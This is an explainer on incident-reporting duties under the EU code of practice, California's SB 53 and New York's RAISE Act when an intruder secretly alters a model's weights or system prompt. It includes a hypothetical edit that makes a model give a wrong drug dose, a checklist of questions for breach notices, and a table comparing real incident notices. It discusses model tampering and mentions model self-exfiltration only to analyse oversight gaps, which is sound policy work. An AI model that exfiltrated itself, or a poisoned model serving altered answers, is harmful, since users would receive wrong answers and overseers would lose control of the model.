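The five-day rule doesn't require an injury. It expressly includes the "exfiltration" of weights, which the code defines as "access or transfer" from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. An intruder must first gain access to a stored checkpoint to edit it, so the rule arguably covers the edit. It is less clear whether the rule applies to weights changed only in GPU memory.

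A company could argue that even an edited checkpoint falls outside the rule. The code refers to breaches that result from the "involvement" of the company's model, which better describes an attack by a model than an attack on one. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the AI Act's explanatory text, likewise describes incidents caused by a model's development or use. A break-in using a stolen password doesn't obviously fit that description. But the code also mentions outsiders taking weights, which it would have little reason to do if it covered only attacks by models.

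Official guidance hasn't settled the question. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents that September, but it covers high-risk AI systems and not the duty for general-purpose models. In November, the Commission added a template showing companies what to include in a report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

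The AI Office might also learn of a harmless alteration through an update to the model's risk report. Companies that sign the code must update this report if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. One example in the code is a "near miss", when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The company must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, but has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

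### Altered weights that have hurt nobody

Suppose an intruder edits a checkpoint so that a model gives the wrong maximum dose of a drug. The company finds the edit two weeks later and knows of no one who has been harmed.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to report the edit? | No | No | Arguably yes, if it has signed the code |
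| Deadline if it does | 15 days, once there is an injury | 72 hours, once there is an injury | 5 days |
| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| Does the company have to tell the public? | No | No, unless the new office adds such a rule | Not as a rule |

The American duties apply only if someone is injured, which the company is badly placed to discover. To connect a poisoning with the altered model, it would have to know which users received the wrong dose and what happened to them afterwards. Someone who fell ill would have little reason to tell an AI company.

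Both state laws also define weights as numbers adjusted through training. If the intruder put the wrong dose in the system prompt instead, the clause on weights wouldn't apply, even if someone died. The EU code mentions "associated assets" alongside weights but doesn't define them, so it's unclear whether a system prompt counts.

Other laws, such as those on personal data, can require companies to notify people after a theft. Those notices concern the stolen data, so a company could comply without examining its model.

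### Questions to put to a notice

Five questions settle most cases:

1. Which system did the intruder reach?
2. Could the intruder write to it?
3. Did anyone compare the checkpoint, system prompt and code in service with trusted copies?
4. Who checked?
5. Did the company rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials?

Knowing which system the intruder reached is sometimes enough. The thief at Mixpanel reached a system that had no connection to the model, so the other questions hardly matter. An intruder who got into the AI company's own systems but could only read files could not have changed the model directly, unless they found credentials that allowed more. If the intruder could write to anything that affects answers, only a comparison with known good copies can show whether the model and the software around it are intact.

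An outside investigator has less reason than the company to play down the damage. But a firm hired to trace how an intruder got in may never have examined a model checkpoint, so it helps to know what the company hired it to do. Rebuilding machines and replacing credentials helps protect the model's future answers but doesn't show whether its earlier ones were sound.

| | DeepSeek, January 2025 | OpenAI on Mixpanel | OpenAI on Axios | Hugging Face, 16 July 2026 |
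|---|---|---|---|---|
| System reached | Not named | A supplier's analytics system | The process that signs Mac apps | Dataset workers, then several internal clusters |
| Write access | Not stated | None to OpenAI's systems | Malicious code ran inside the process | Control of some machines; not stated for models |
| Comparison with trusted copies | Not stated | Not needed for the model | Published Mac software validated, method not given | Own software "verified clean"; no check of models described |
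| Who checked | Not stated | OpenAI | OpenAI, with an outside forensics firm | Hugging Face, with outside specialists |
| Rebuilding and replacement | Not stated | Stopped using Mixpanel | New certificate and new versions of the apps | Machines rebuilt, affected credentials replaced |

Comparing model files would have answered the most important open question for only one of these four notices, Hugging Face's. The company didn't need to make every comparison itself, because anyone who had published a model there and kept the original could hash both copies and see whether they matched.
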